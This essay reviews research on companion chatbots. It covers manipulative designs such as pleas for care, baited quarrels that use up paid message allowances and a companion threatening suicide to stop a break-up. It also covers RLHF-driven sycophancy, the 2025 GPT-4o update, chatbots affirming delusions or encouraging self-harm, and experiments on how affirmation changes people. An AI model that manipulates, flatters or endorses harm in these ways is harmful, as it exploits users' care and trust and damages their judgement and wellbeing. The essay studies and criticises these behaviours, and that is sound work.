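Critics argue that companion chatbots exploit a good impulse, people's tendency to look after those they feel close to. A chatbot says it is lonely, frightened or hurt, and the user responds with time, attention and sometimes money. The company benefits from this, while the user, in the critics' view, has made a sacrifice to meet a need the chatbot doesn't have.

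Researchers can check whether companions make such pleas, whether users then stay longer or pay more, and how much the company gains as a result. Whether a chatbot could have needs at all is partly a philosophical question, but critics can show that some claimed needs are false without settling it. Hiniker's team saw chatbots ask users to do chores to earn money for the chatbot, and to change schools so that the two could be closer together. A chatbot has no use for pocket money, and changing schools would not bring a user closer to it.

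The facts alone don't establish this moral conclusion, though. A florist profits from people's love for their mothers without exploiting anyone, because the mothers get the flowers. So the argument needs another premise, roughly that it is wrong to profit from people's care by inventing someone who needs it. Even that is too broad, since novelists also profit from readers' care for invented people in trouble.

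### What the companions did

Chen and Hiniker studied how a company's interest in profit might show up in the design of an AI partner. A second paper, *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), appears to draw on the same 16 people and gives more detail about the method. The interviews were held over Zoom in the spring and summer of 2026 and lasted 66 minutes on average. Twelve participants then chose screenshots of important moments from their chat histories, and a thirteenth provided a complete log.

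The companions sometimes manufactured closeness by pushing the relationship forward themselves. Hiniker's team gives an example involving Claude, a general assistant. A woman who used it for routine tasks asked it for an essay, and it added an acknowledgements section thanking "my human romantic partner". She took this as a confession, asked Claude about their relationship, and they became a couple.

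Companions also encouraged users to feel responsible by coaxing them into talking longer and claiming to need their care. One interviewee in the workshop paper by Hiniker's team came to think her companion was "the one who needs companionship more", because he could feel alive only while chatting with users. If she believed that, closing the app would have seemed unkind.

Some companions also overrode what users wanted. Chen and Hiniker report unwanted sexual approaches and companions that begged for love. When one user suggested ending the relationship, the companion threatened suicide. People rightly treat such a threat from a partner as an emergency and drop everything else. A chatbot's threat appeals to the same sense of duty, though no life is at risk. This happened to one person in a small group, so it shows that a companion can make such a threat, but not how often companions do.

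Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which they define as interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships, in a way that serves the product at the user's expense. Hiniker and her co-authors had earlier listed seven kinds, based on interviews with people in AI romances, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's exploratory conversations with characters on Character.AI. The table gives an example of each kind and how the company might gain from it.

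| Pattern | Example | How the company might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Baiting users into arguments | The companion accuses the user of not "really" loving it | Users reported running out of free messages and having to pay |
| Soliciting care | "Please don't forget me" | Sales of virtual gifts, or charges for the time spent comforting it |
| Manufacturing intimacy | ChatGPT wishes it could reach through the screen and hug the user | Stronger attachment leads to subscriptions, and confessions supply data for advertising |
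| Endless coaxing | A user mentions a nine o'clock curfew, and the companion says a few more minutes won't hurt | More advertisements seen and message limits reached |
| Isolating users | The chatbot offers to help get the user's parents out of town | The user comes to depend on the chatbot for support |
| Excessive validation | The companion recasts giving up easily as taking responsibility for oneself | One user told ChatGPT it was seducing them into thinking of resubscribing |
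| Gaslighting | A chatbot tells a user to stop taking medication and hide it from her parents | The user trusts the chatbot's judgement over their own |

Hiniker's team documents the examples much better than the companies' gains. For most rows, the team reasons about how a company could make money but doesn't show that one did. The medication example also fits the definition poorly. The user had complained about how the pills made her feel, and the chatbot took her side. The advice was dangerous, but it looks more like sycophancy than a way of using her wish to care for others, and it is hard to see what Character.AI would earn from it.

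The interviews in the workshop paper are probably Chen and Hiniker's own, still under way at the time. The agreement between the two papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

### Quarrels and message limits

Baited arguments come closest to showing every step the critics allege, because an argument that upsets the user can also make money. Users described companions that accused them of being secretly interested in someone else, in terms they found "deeply insecure" and "so unreasonable". Hiniker and her colleagues think such accusations work because people want to defend themselves when falsely accused and to make peace after an argument. Both take many short messages. One user said that during arguments "the free conversation limit gets used up really quickly", after which continuing costs money. Other users had to watch advertisements before they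 could continue.

Running out of free messages during a quarrel is nasty for the user, who has to pay or leave it unfinished. But a long, happy conversation uses up the allowance too, and the company charges the same to continue it. To show that quarrels are profitable, someone would need evidence that users are more likely to pay during them than during pleasant chats of similar length. Evidence that accusations became more frequent as the free messages ran out would be even more damning. Companies could check both in their records, but the interviews don't contain enough evidence to do so.

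Attachment can also lead users to pay without any quarrel. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyses a collection of Reddit posts. One user kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable, and another was thinking of spending money they didn't really have to see how a new companion would develop. Both cases support the claim that companies profit from attachment, but neither shows that a plea for care produced the attachment.

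### Complaints about Replika

Two larger studies of Replika show how often some of these behaviours appear in collections of bad experiences. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) sorts harmful replies into categories. One is "relational transgression", which covers conduct that would be an offence in a human relationship. It includes disregard for the user's feelings, and control, in which Replika openly asserts power over the user. The paper distinguishes control from manipulation, which is subtler. For example, Replika might express jealousy when a user talks about human relationships, so that the user feels guilty.

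Manipulation made up 3.5% of cases and simulated infidelity 3%. These percentages seem to be shares of roughly 10,000 harmful exchanges, since a category with 825 cases is listed as 8%. They don't show how common manipulation was among all Replika users or conversations.

A companion that makes the user feel guilty about a human friendship fits the critics' argument well, because its jealousy works through the user's concern for it. Simulated infidelity fits less well. When a companion professes love for somebody else, the user may spend time confronting or forgiving it, but also has a strong reason to delete the app, so a company trying to keep customers is unlikely to choose this. The infidelity more likely comes from the model's training text, as jealousy can.

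Sexual advances have a clearer connection to revenue. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) started with 154,315 Google Play reviews of Replika from 2017 to 2023. They removed very short and fairly long reviews and kept 35,105 with negative sentiment. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of those as complaints of sexual harassment, and human readers confirmed 800.

In 177 of the 800 reviews (22.1%), users complained that Replika persisted after they had objected or shown discomfort. In 85, a safety measure had failed. One reviewer chose the "brother" setting to avoid advances and got them anyway. 93 reviews (11.6%) described what the researchers call a "seductive marketing scheme", in which the chatbot started a romantic or sexual interaction and the app then asked for a subscription to continue. Some users received a blurred photograph they hadn't asked for, followed by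 an advertisement for the premium plan.

A language model can flirt without anyone planning it, but someone had to build the blurred photographs and the paywall. They are therefore better evidence of commercial gain than anything in the romance interviews, whatever the company intended. They are weaker evidence that the design exploits the wish to care for others, since the offer appeals mainly to curiosity and desire. One reviewer's companion appealed to both caring and desire when, at the seventh message, it invited them to look at blurred lingerie pictures because it "missed" them.

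The 800 complaints are about 0.5% of the reviews the researchers collected, and such complaints didn't exceed 2.97% in any month. People who write reviews aren't typical users, and angry people may be more likely to write one. But the human readers checked only the reviews GPT-3.5 had flagged, so they would have missed complaints it didn't flag, and the length limit removed the most detailed accounts.

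*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues, 2025) found concern about emotional manipulation by companies in only 2.3% of posts in a Reddit community devoted to relationships with AI partners. This is some evidence against the idea that most users feel exploited, but weaker evidence that they aren't being exploited, because people may not notice successful manipulation.

### When an invented need is wrong

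In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) criticize these products on moral grounds, using the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that stands in the way of the good life it seems to promise. They argue that a companion promises intimacy while its structure rules out a genuinely reciprocal relationship that respects the user's autonomy. A lonely user keeps investing in the companion, hoping to get something it can't give.

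This describes some users well. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants wanted her companion beside her whenever she saw beautiful scenery, and felt a sense of loss because he couldn't be. But not everyone wants reciprocity. Another participant did most of the talking and didn't really ask how his companion felt, and a third liked not having to validate anyone else's emotions. The promise Muldoon and Parke describe isn't cruel to people who weren't hoping for it. They are also harder to exploit through their wish to care, since they came to the chatbot partly for a break from caring for others.

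Looking after someone usually comes to an end, as when a child grows up or a friend gets over the flu. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* lists the absence of natural endpoints as one of the two traits that most clearly cause direct harm, along with the risk that the company closes the product. Software doesn't age, and designers who work in short product cycles may never see how people behave in the later stages of a relationship. Designers may also give users what they want in the moment, even when those users would, on reflection, prefer not to want it. Sony AI describes the project as a vocabulary for discussing risks and benefits, not as a case against companions, but the point supports the critics because a user can never finish caring for a companion that says it is lonely every evening.

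Comparing AI companions with the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet from the 1990s, helps clarify the objection. In Tech Policy Press' *When Users Say Goodbye to AI*, Laura Karpas calls the toy a kind of predecessor of AI companions. A child who fed one was responding to a need that didn't exist, and the manufacturer profited. Few people would call that exploitation, because the manufacturer made its money when it sold the toy, and the toy required only a few button presses and didn't comment on the child's friends.

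Inventing a need for a character can be harmless. It is much harder to defend when meeting that need makes users give up something they would rather keep, such as an evening's revision or a friendship, and the company earns more each time they give in. This narrower objection does not apply to novels or virtual pets, but it still applies to a companion that threatens suicide to stop a break-up, at least where the company profits when the user stays.

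### Users who asked for it

A companion's neediness is sometimes part of a story that the user chose. One man in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* had set up a character who was ill and needed looking after. A woman told her companion that she was pregnant, because she thought a child could keep him company when she returned to the real world. They then acted out prenatal check-ups and shopped for baby clothes. She already wished to care for someone, and the companion let her act on that wish. It would be odd to accuse the developer of inventing a need that came from the user.

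Choosing a character doesn't mean consenting to everything it does. A participant in Chen and Hiniker's study started a relationship with a companion that another user had based on a possessive man in a novel. She hadn't read the book, and the companion's toxic behaviour surprised her. She wanted the company to filter what such characters say. Even someone who asks for a jealous boyfriend may want him to stop when she steps out of the story and says she has an exam tomorrow.

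Users may also dislike a companion that accepts a goodbye too readily. One woman, angry with her companion, said goodbye and told it she was going to bed. It replied "Goodnight", which upset her more because she had wanted it to notice that something was wrong. A kind person might have asked about it once and then let her sleep, and a companion could be designed to do the same without pleading.

Most of the 16 participants thought their relationships had done them good overall. Thirteen had been in conflict with their companions, and seven had broken up with them, of whom five later went back. One said that being without the companion was "like taking drugs", which suggests that the product had too strong a hold. But people mostly said they returned because they were lonely or had nobody to share things with, and a companion that demanded nothing of them could have drawn them back too. The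 returns support the worry that users become dependent more than the claim that companion designs exploit their wish to care for others.

The group was small and self-selected. Chen and Hiniker recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord and approached people who had already spoken publicly about their relationships. They also asked directly about arguments and break-ups, which may have made conflict seem more prominent than it was in daily life. Enthusiasts may also have played down conflict to defend a partner that other people mock. Apart from experiments on goodbyes by De Freitas and colleagues, the case rests mainly on interviews, reviews and posts, which can't show how much less time or money users would have spent without the chatbots' pleas.

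One participant's experience suggests that the pleas aren't necessary. His previous girlfriend hadn't liked him talking to anyone, but his companion encouraged him to live his life. He said the companion had made him a better boyfriend for the future. A companion can evidently win affection without demanding to be looked after, so a developer can't easily excuse the demands as necessary for a believable relationship.

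### Knowing that it is software

Adult users nearly always know that they are talking to a program, so on one view companion chatbots don't deceive them. On this view, a person who comforts a chatbot is no more fooled than a reader who weeps over a character in a novel.

Labelling a companion as AI corrects only the false belief that it is human. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* describes a test in which researchers asked a Meta AI chatbot to promise not to tell anyone a secret. It replied, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul." The platform still receives what users type, but an ordinary user might have believed the promise, even knowing that the chatbot was a machine. Likewise, a user can know that a companion is artificial without realising that each reply in a quarrel uses up a paid allowance.

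There is some evidence that the pleas can work even on users who have no false beliefs about the chatbot. One Reddit user in the 2026 study by Namvarpour and colleagues knew the chatbot wasn't real, but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. The person who pressed "regenerate" also felt bad. Michal Luria, a researcher interviewed by Tech Policy Press, says that people respond to companions socially "in a way that we don't really control", and the politeness experiments of the 1990s also suggest this.

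These few accounts don't establish how common such guilt is. The Reddit collection covers 3,930 posts that a language model judged likely to come from teenagers, and the researchers told the same model to look especially for dependence and distress when it picked out quotations. But the accounts do show that for some people, knowing the companion isn't real doesn't remove the effect. The effect also goes beyond what a sad novel usually does. Readers who cry over a character usually carry on with their plans, but this user was wondering whether to pursue a real person.

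Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* treats chatbots' human-like manner as deceptive in itself and calls for them to stop pretending to be human. That goes too far where users understand and enjoy the pretence. Exploitation is a better basis for criticism because it doesn't require users to believe anything false. A gambler who knows the exact odds on a fruit machine can still reasonably complain that its designers built it to exploit his weakness.

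Knowing that a companion's loneliness is invented still matters, because it lets people decide what they want. Someone who knows this, likes being needed, and can put the phone down when she has work to do is in much the same position as the owner of a virtual pet. Another of Chen and Hiniker's participants called her relationship an addiction, said she knew it was bad, and was trying to break away. If a companion responded by begging her to stay, her understanding of how it worked would not make the plea fairer. Developers could learn a lot about which kind of user they have by offering a setting that turns the pleas off.

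## Whether mirroring and agreement help or harm users

Agreement and emotional mirroring feel to users like being understood, so they are harder to notice than open pressure, such as a companion begging the user to stay. The evidence on them comes from chat logs, experiments on people and mathematical analysis of how chatbots are trained, but only the experiments can show that agreement changes what someone thinks or intends to do.

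### How ratings teach a model to agree

The model that learns to predict people's judgements of replies, called a reward model, usually learns from comparisons. A rater reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one, and the reward model learns to give replies scores that predict such choices. In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, the chance that reply A beats reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

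P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is a logistic function. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

Suppose a man tells his companion chatbot that he will resign tomorrow because his manager ignored him in a meeting. The chatbot could tell him he is right to go (reply A), or sympathise and ask how he would pay the rent (reply B). If 60 out of 100 raters prefer A, the reward model should score A about 0.41 points higher than B, because the formula converts that gap to a 60% preference for A.

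Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores without straying too far from its original behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised form of this step. Training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(β × score), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A higher β means that developers push harder for high scores. If the chatbot originally gave A and B equally often, training with β = 1 makes it give A 60% of the time, which matches how often the raters prefer A. With β = 5 it gives A 88% of the time, so it favours A much more strongly than the raters do.

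Training increases agreement when agreeing replies make up a larger share of the high-scoring replies than of all replies. Under heavy training, a few flattering replies with very high scores can be enough, even if corrections score better on average. Training amplifies replies the model already gives, so a model that almost never endorses a particular falsehood will change little.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 replies that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies and kept only the one with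 the highest score. As the number of replies to choose from grew, the chatbot agreed more on the questions where the reward model favoured agreement and less on the others.

So rating-based training doesn't always make a model more sycophantic, and on most of these questions it pushed the model towards the truth. But a rater could look up the answers to these questions, and can't look up whether the man's manager meant to snub him. Raters of companion conversations have less evidence to weigh against the pleasantness of agreement, so they probably prefer the agreeing reply more often, though this experiment didn't test that.

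Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kind or because they share the user's mistake. Based on the second explanation, Shapira and his co-authors conjecture that training should produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply. For example, a man who has already decided to resign has a stake in the reply that a hired rater does not.

As a remedy, the paper also derives a penalty to subtract from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 on reply A would return the chatbot to giving each reply half the time. The mathematics is sound, but applying the penalty requires software that can recognise agreement, even when it is implied, and someone who knows that the belief is false. The developer of a companion chatbot rarely knows who was right in a quarrel that only the user has described.

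### The GPT-4o update of 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that, as well as flattering users, the update validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. People who press those buttons are rating answers to their own messages, so the case fits the conjecture about self-rating well, but it can't confirm the conjecture because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the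 model used memory and fresh data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and never published a test of each change separately.

The failure of the checks before release is just as relevant to companions. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard tests looked good too, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive. The company was already researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but hadn't made that work part of its release process.

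A developer who tests new versions of a companion app by asking whether users enjoy them would probably make the same mistake. Enjoyable conversation is almost the whole purpose of a companion app, so its developer has even less reason to distrust a good score.

### Whether chatbots mirror feelings or amplify them

*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of mirroring on companion apps, uses screenshots posted from January 2022 to December 2023 on Reddit forums about companions such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai. Of the 107,033 images collected, 39,554 showed chatbot conversations. An AI model transcribed these with about 90% accuracy in a checked sample, yielding 216,345 messages. Most of the conversations were short, with a median of five messages.

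The researchers next ran every message through a classifier, a program trained on labelled Reddit comments to recognise emotions. It gives each emotion a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the scores for eight: joy, sadness, disgust, fear, surprise, anger, love and optimism. They then compared each user's message with the reply that followed.

The emotions in users' messages and chatbots' replies were clearly related. When a user's message was mainly joyful, for example, the reply was much more likely to be joyful than chance would predict. Users' and chatbots' emotions also changed in more similar ways over real conversations than when users and chatbots were paired at random. The average similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.46, significantly above zero, but this result is less informative. The measure can't fall below zero when none of the scores are negative, so almost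 any pair of emotional texts would score above zero.

For each emotion, Chu and colleagues also estimated a slope, the average rise in the chatbot's score for each one-point rise in the user's. They report slopes from 0.089 for fear to 0.333 for joy, but their results table gives a lower slope for surprise, 0.068. The slope for anger was 0.113. If one message scores 0.5 higher than another for anger, the reply to it scores about 0.06 higher on average, compared with about 0.17 for joy.

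These slopes are good evidence of mirroring, but they don't support the paper's further claim that chatbots amplify feelings. A slope of 0.113 for anger means that when the user shows more anger, the reply does too, but by only about a ninth as much. Classifier errors probably make the slopes look smaller than they are, but the errors would have to be very large to hide the slope above one that amplification would require. On average, the replies also showed less anger and disgust than the users' messages, more joy and optimism, and slightly more sadness.

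The argument for amplification relies on a separate test. Chu's team took the first message in each conversation where a user's score for some emotion passed 0.5, and found that the reply scored above the chatbots' usual level for that emotion. They call this escalation. But a chatbot whose anger score is usually 0.05 would count as escalating if it answered a furious message with a score of 0.2, even though its reply would be much calmer than the user's message.

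The worrying kind of amplification happens in the user. A woman who is irritated with her sister might read a reply that echoes her irritation and write back angrier. To detect this, researchers would need to compare her next message with what she would have written after a calmer reply. The study doesn't test for this effect, and a small slope doesn't rule it out, since a few words of encouragement can be enough to cause it.

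The classifier also can't distinguish sharing a feeling from responding well to it. "I'm so sorry, that's heartbreaking" and a declaration that life is hopeless may both score high for sadness, but only the first is what a good friend would say. The study's figures on harmful content have the same problem. According to labels from GPT-4.1, chatbots "played along" in about 60–70% of cases when users' messages suddenly turned sexual or violent, but those labels matched human labels only 61% of the time. In one listed example, a user says he has murdered the chatbot's family and it calls him a monster, which looks like an exchange between two characters in a story.

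In a more alarming example, a chatbot did not mirror the user's emotions at all. The user wrote that nobody would miss them and that they would try to end their life that night, and the chatbot replied, "Goodbye". A chatbot that had recognized the despair in that message might at least have responded to it.

People post screenshots because something in them was funny, touching or shocking, so the collection over-represents extremes. The models are also from 2022 and 2023. The study found a correlation between the emotions in two sets of messages, but it does not show whether the users ended up better or worse off.

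### Agreement in delusional conversations

The most serious reports of harm from agreement concern people who came to believe false and sometimes dangerous things during long conversations with a chatbot. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained the full chat logs of 19 such people. Some volunteered through a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by chatbots. Journalists referred a few whose stories they had investigated. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion.

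The records contain 391,562 messages, most exchanged with ChatGPT. Although ChatGPT is a general assistant, all 19 users expressed friendship or romantic interest towards it. About half discussed invented scientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. One user became convinced that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs and later died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

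The chatbots gave a reflective summary, restating what the user had said, in 36.3% of their messages. In 37.5%, they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One chatbot told a user that their thought was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multi-billion-dollar IP". These percentages come from Gemini 3 Flash, which labelled the messages using 28 categories that the researchers had written. On a sample of 560, its labels matched those of the majority of human labellers 78% of the time.

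The paper counts both as sycophancy, and puts sycophancy's overall share of chatbot messages at more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. That total mixes very different behaviours. Counsellors use reflective summaries to check that they have understood, and a false belief can be summarised without being endorsed. Telling someone with an invented theory of physics that he has made history endorses the theory, so the 37.5% figure is more worrying. Moore and colleagues also noticed chatbots combining the two by restating a user's idea in grander terms than the user had. Of the behaviours in these studies, this one best fits the term "amplification".

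The researchers also checked by hand 69 messages from the logs in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged the user's pain after 66.2% of them, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. When users voiced violent thoughts about others, it encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. Acknowledging users' pain was appropriate, but the chatbot failed them when it didn't oppose the harm they were considering, or supported it.

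None of this shows that agreement caused the delusions, because there is no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Chatbots may have flattered those users just as often. Some of the 19 may also have already held beliefs that prompted the model's grandiose replies. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages, but the cause is unclear here too. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are settling in for a long talk may become romantic.

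The logs come from only 19 people, but they are still useful because they record what the chatbot actually said when agreement went badly wrong, rather than someone's memory of it. A chatbot does something bad when it tells a deluded person he is a genius, whether or not he would have recovered otherwise.

### What other models do

The delusion logs come mostly from GPT-4o. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) created *INTIMA*, a benchmark for comparing models on the same set of test messages. They started with 53 Reddit posts about emotional relationships with ChatGPT and identified behaviours such as naming the chatbot, confessing love or preferring it to people. They then used three language models to help write 368 messages, each showing a user behaving in one of these ways.

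Google's Gemma-3, Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each answered every message once. A fifth model, Qwen-3, judged whether the answers encouraged companionship (for example, by flattering the user or claiming feelings) or maintained boundaries (for example, by suggesting a human friend). All four encouraged companionship more than they maintained boundaries, Gemma-3 most and Phi-4 least.

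The models also differed in when they set boundaries. When users declared love or friendship, Claude was the most likely to insist that it wasn't a person. When users revealed loneliness, grief or mental illness, Claude set as few boundaries as Gemma-3, while o3-mini set more. Kaffee and colleagues find it worrying that models set fewer boundaries as users become more vulnerable.

That conclusion depends on what counts as a good answer. Claude told one user with anxiety and depression that their feelings were valid and that it was okay not to be okay. The paper contrasts this with Phi-4's answer, which also advised contacting a professional. Ideally a chatbot would do both, but Claude's answer acknowledges a feeling and endorses nothing false. The benchmark's definition of sycophancy includes validating emotions "without appropriate nuance", so scores depend heavily on how Qwen-3 applies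 that phrase. A friendly follow-up question can also count against a model, as an attempt to retain the user.

INTIMA is therefore a better measure of how companion-like a model is than of how harmful it is. It also tests general models on a single message, without a persona. These models would presumably set fewer boundaries if an app instructed them to play a girlfriend.

Newer models are still sycophantic. OpenAI reported changes to reduce sycophancy when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but the model remained substantially sycophantic on *ELEPHANT*. About 12% of the conversations in the delusion logs were with GPT-5, and these still contained both sycophancy and delusional content, though there were too few for a fair comparison with GPT-4o. Anthropic's figures from 2026 show sycophancy in a quarter of Claude's conversations about relationships, which suggests that it remains a problem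 in personal advice even when a company is looking for it.

### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

The best evidence that agreement changes people comes from Cheng and colleagues, whose final paper appeared in *Science* in March 2026. They first compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The human rate for these posts was zero by design, because the researchers selected them for that verdict. Reddit's verdicts can be wrong, but it is hard to believe that about half of these were.

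In the live experiment, people discussed a quarrel of their own, and affirmation made them surer they were right and less willing to make amends. In two further experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being a person in a quarrel whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised what that person had done. In the first, those who read support rated themselves about two points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who read criticism, and 1.3 points less willing to repair the relationship. The differences were somewhat smaller in the second.

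People were randomly assigned a reply to read, so the differences between the groups were caused by the replies. We can't tell how much of the effect came from the supportive reply, because the other group read a reply that sided with the Reddit verdict, which may have made them humbler than no reply would have. This hardly matters to a developer choosing between two chatbots, but someone deciding whether to confide in a chatbot or keep quiet needs to know how a supportive reply compares with no reply.

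The first of these experiments also compared warm, human-like replies with neutral, machine-like ones. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to apologise. This suggests that the harm comes from the endorsement rather than the warmth, and that making a chatbot sound colder would not protect users if it still endorsed everything.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, which also made no significant difference. Labeling a chatbot as an AI is therefore unlikely to weaken the effect of telling users they are right. Participants who saw the adviser as more objective were affected more strongly, which may be a particular problem for chatbots if users think software is impartial.

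One likely explanation is that the affirming chatbot less often mentioned the other person or considered their point of view, as Cheng and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis reported in their earlier preprint. Someone who spends eight messages on his own grievance may have less reason to think of apologising.

Participants also trusted the affirming chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In the preprint's two experiments, they rated its replies about 9% higher in quality. A company that trained its model on those ratings would teach it to affirm users, even though affirmation had made people less willing to apologise.

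All of this happened in a single session. The participants were US adults with an average age of 38. The researchers kept the real quarrels fairly minor to avoid causing distress.

### Longer use and well-being

Users may talk to a companion chatbot every day for a year, and single-session studies can't show the effects of that. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

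In the trial's best-known result, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end, and they socialised less with others. This is a correlation, because participants chose how much to use it beyond the required minimum, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot for longer. Voice and topic were assigned at random, so the trial supports causal claims about them, but their effects were smaller and mixed. For instance, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent.

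The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT made people lonelier overall. It also didn't vary how much the chatbot agreed with users. Its closest test of emotional style was the engaging voice, which did no clear harm compared with text.

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who had used Character.AI for over a month, 237 of whom also donated chat records. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the Stanford-led study in 2026. Only 11.8% of respondents gave companionship as their main reason for using the platform, but 51% described their favourite chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner".

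People who said they used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, on a scale covering life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. So did people whose descriptions or chat records suggested companionship. People may be reluctant to tick a box saying they use a chatbot for company, so finding the same result with all three measures of use makes it more convincing.

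Zhang and colleagues report that the gap in well-being between companionship users and people with other main reasons for using chatbots was larger among intensive users. Among the people with other reasons, well-being was higher by 0.30 for each step up in intensity. For companionship users, that slope was lower by 0.31, or about zero. Heavy companionship users therefore reported much the same well-being as light ones, and the gap was larger because other heavy users reported feeling better, not because heavy companionship users reported feeling worse.

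By contrast, companionship users who confided more in the chatbot reported lower well-being, with a slope of about −0.30. Their chat records help explain why, since conversations with a lot of disclosure often concerned emotional distress, and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People in that much distress already have low well-being and a strong reason to tell someone. Neither pattern was statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions instead.

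The study surveyed people only once, so it shows only correlation, as its authors acknowledge. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) goes further in its headline and quotes the senior researcher, Diyi Yang, as saying that many people "actually feel more lonely" when engaging with AI. That may be true, but a single survey can't show that chatbots caused the loneliness, since people with fewer close friends were more likely to seek companionship from them.

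*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed the same adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Loneliness led people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that use predicted more loneliness later. The order of events makes it less likely that loneliness alone explains the link, but something else, such as a divorce or an illness, could still have caused both the chatbot use and the later loneliness.

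### Which users and which kinds of agreement

The case against agreement is strongest when a chatbot endorses what someone did in a quarrel. Experiments show that this makes ordinary adults more sure of themselves and less inclined to make peace, at least for an hour or so. Because these adults weren't particularly vulnerable, developers of companion chatbots can't assume the problem is limited to a few troubled users. The main causal evidence that any effect lasts longer comes from the three-week experiment by Ibrahim's team, in which people with an agreeable chatbot grew less satisfied with their real social lives.

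The evidence on chatbots that endorse false beliefs comes from people who were severely harmed, and the endorsement may have contributed to that harm. This evidence doesn't show how many other users are at risk. But no user benefits from being told that an imaginary discovery will change history, so developers don't need to know the exact risk before training chatbots to stop endorsing such beliefs.

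There is hardly any evidence that mirroring users' feelings harms them. The screenshots show that companions do it, but nobody has yet randomly assigned users to a companion that echoes their mood or one that stays calm. Such an experiment would cost little. Until someone runs it, it seems reasonable to let a companion sound sad with a sad user, but to be more careful with anger, because sharing a user's anger easily turns into taking a side.

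The experiments include almost no teenagers or people who have used a single companion for months or years. Surveys and chat logs cover these long-term users, but no trial has varied how much their companion agrees with them. A companion that has taken someone's side every night for months may influence them more than an unfamiliar chatbot that does so for eight messages. But long-term users may also learn to discount the praise.

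## When the chatbot writes first

A companion chatbot's language model doesn't run between conversations, even though a message asking how an interview went can make the chatbot seem to have been thinking about the user. Other software has to start the model, give it something to write about and control whether the result is sent. Developers' choices at each step determine how often a user hears from the chatbot and what happens if she ignores it.

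### From a timer to a message

The most detailed record of this process comes from Lita, an experimental companion that ran on the workplace messaging service Slack in early 2026. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) gave it to nine colleagues for about a month and reported the results in *Where the Evidence Lives*. Lita's persona was a casual character of primary-school age who wrote a sentence or two at a time.

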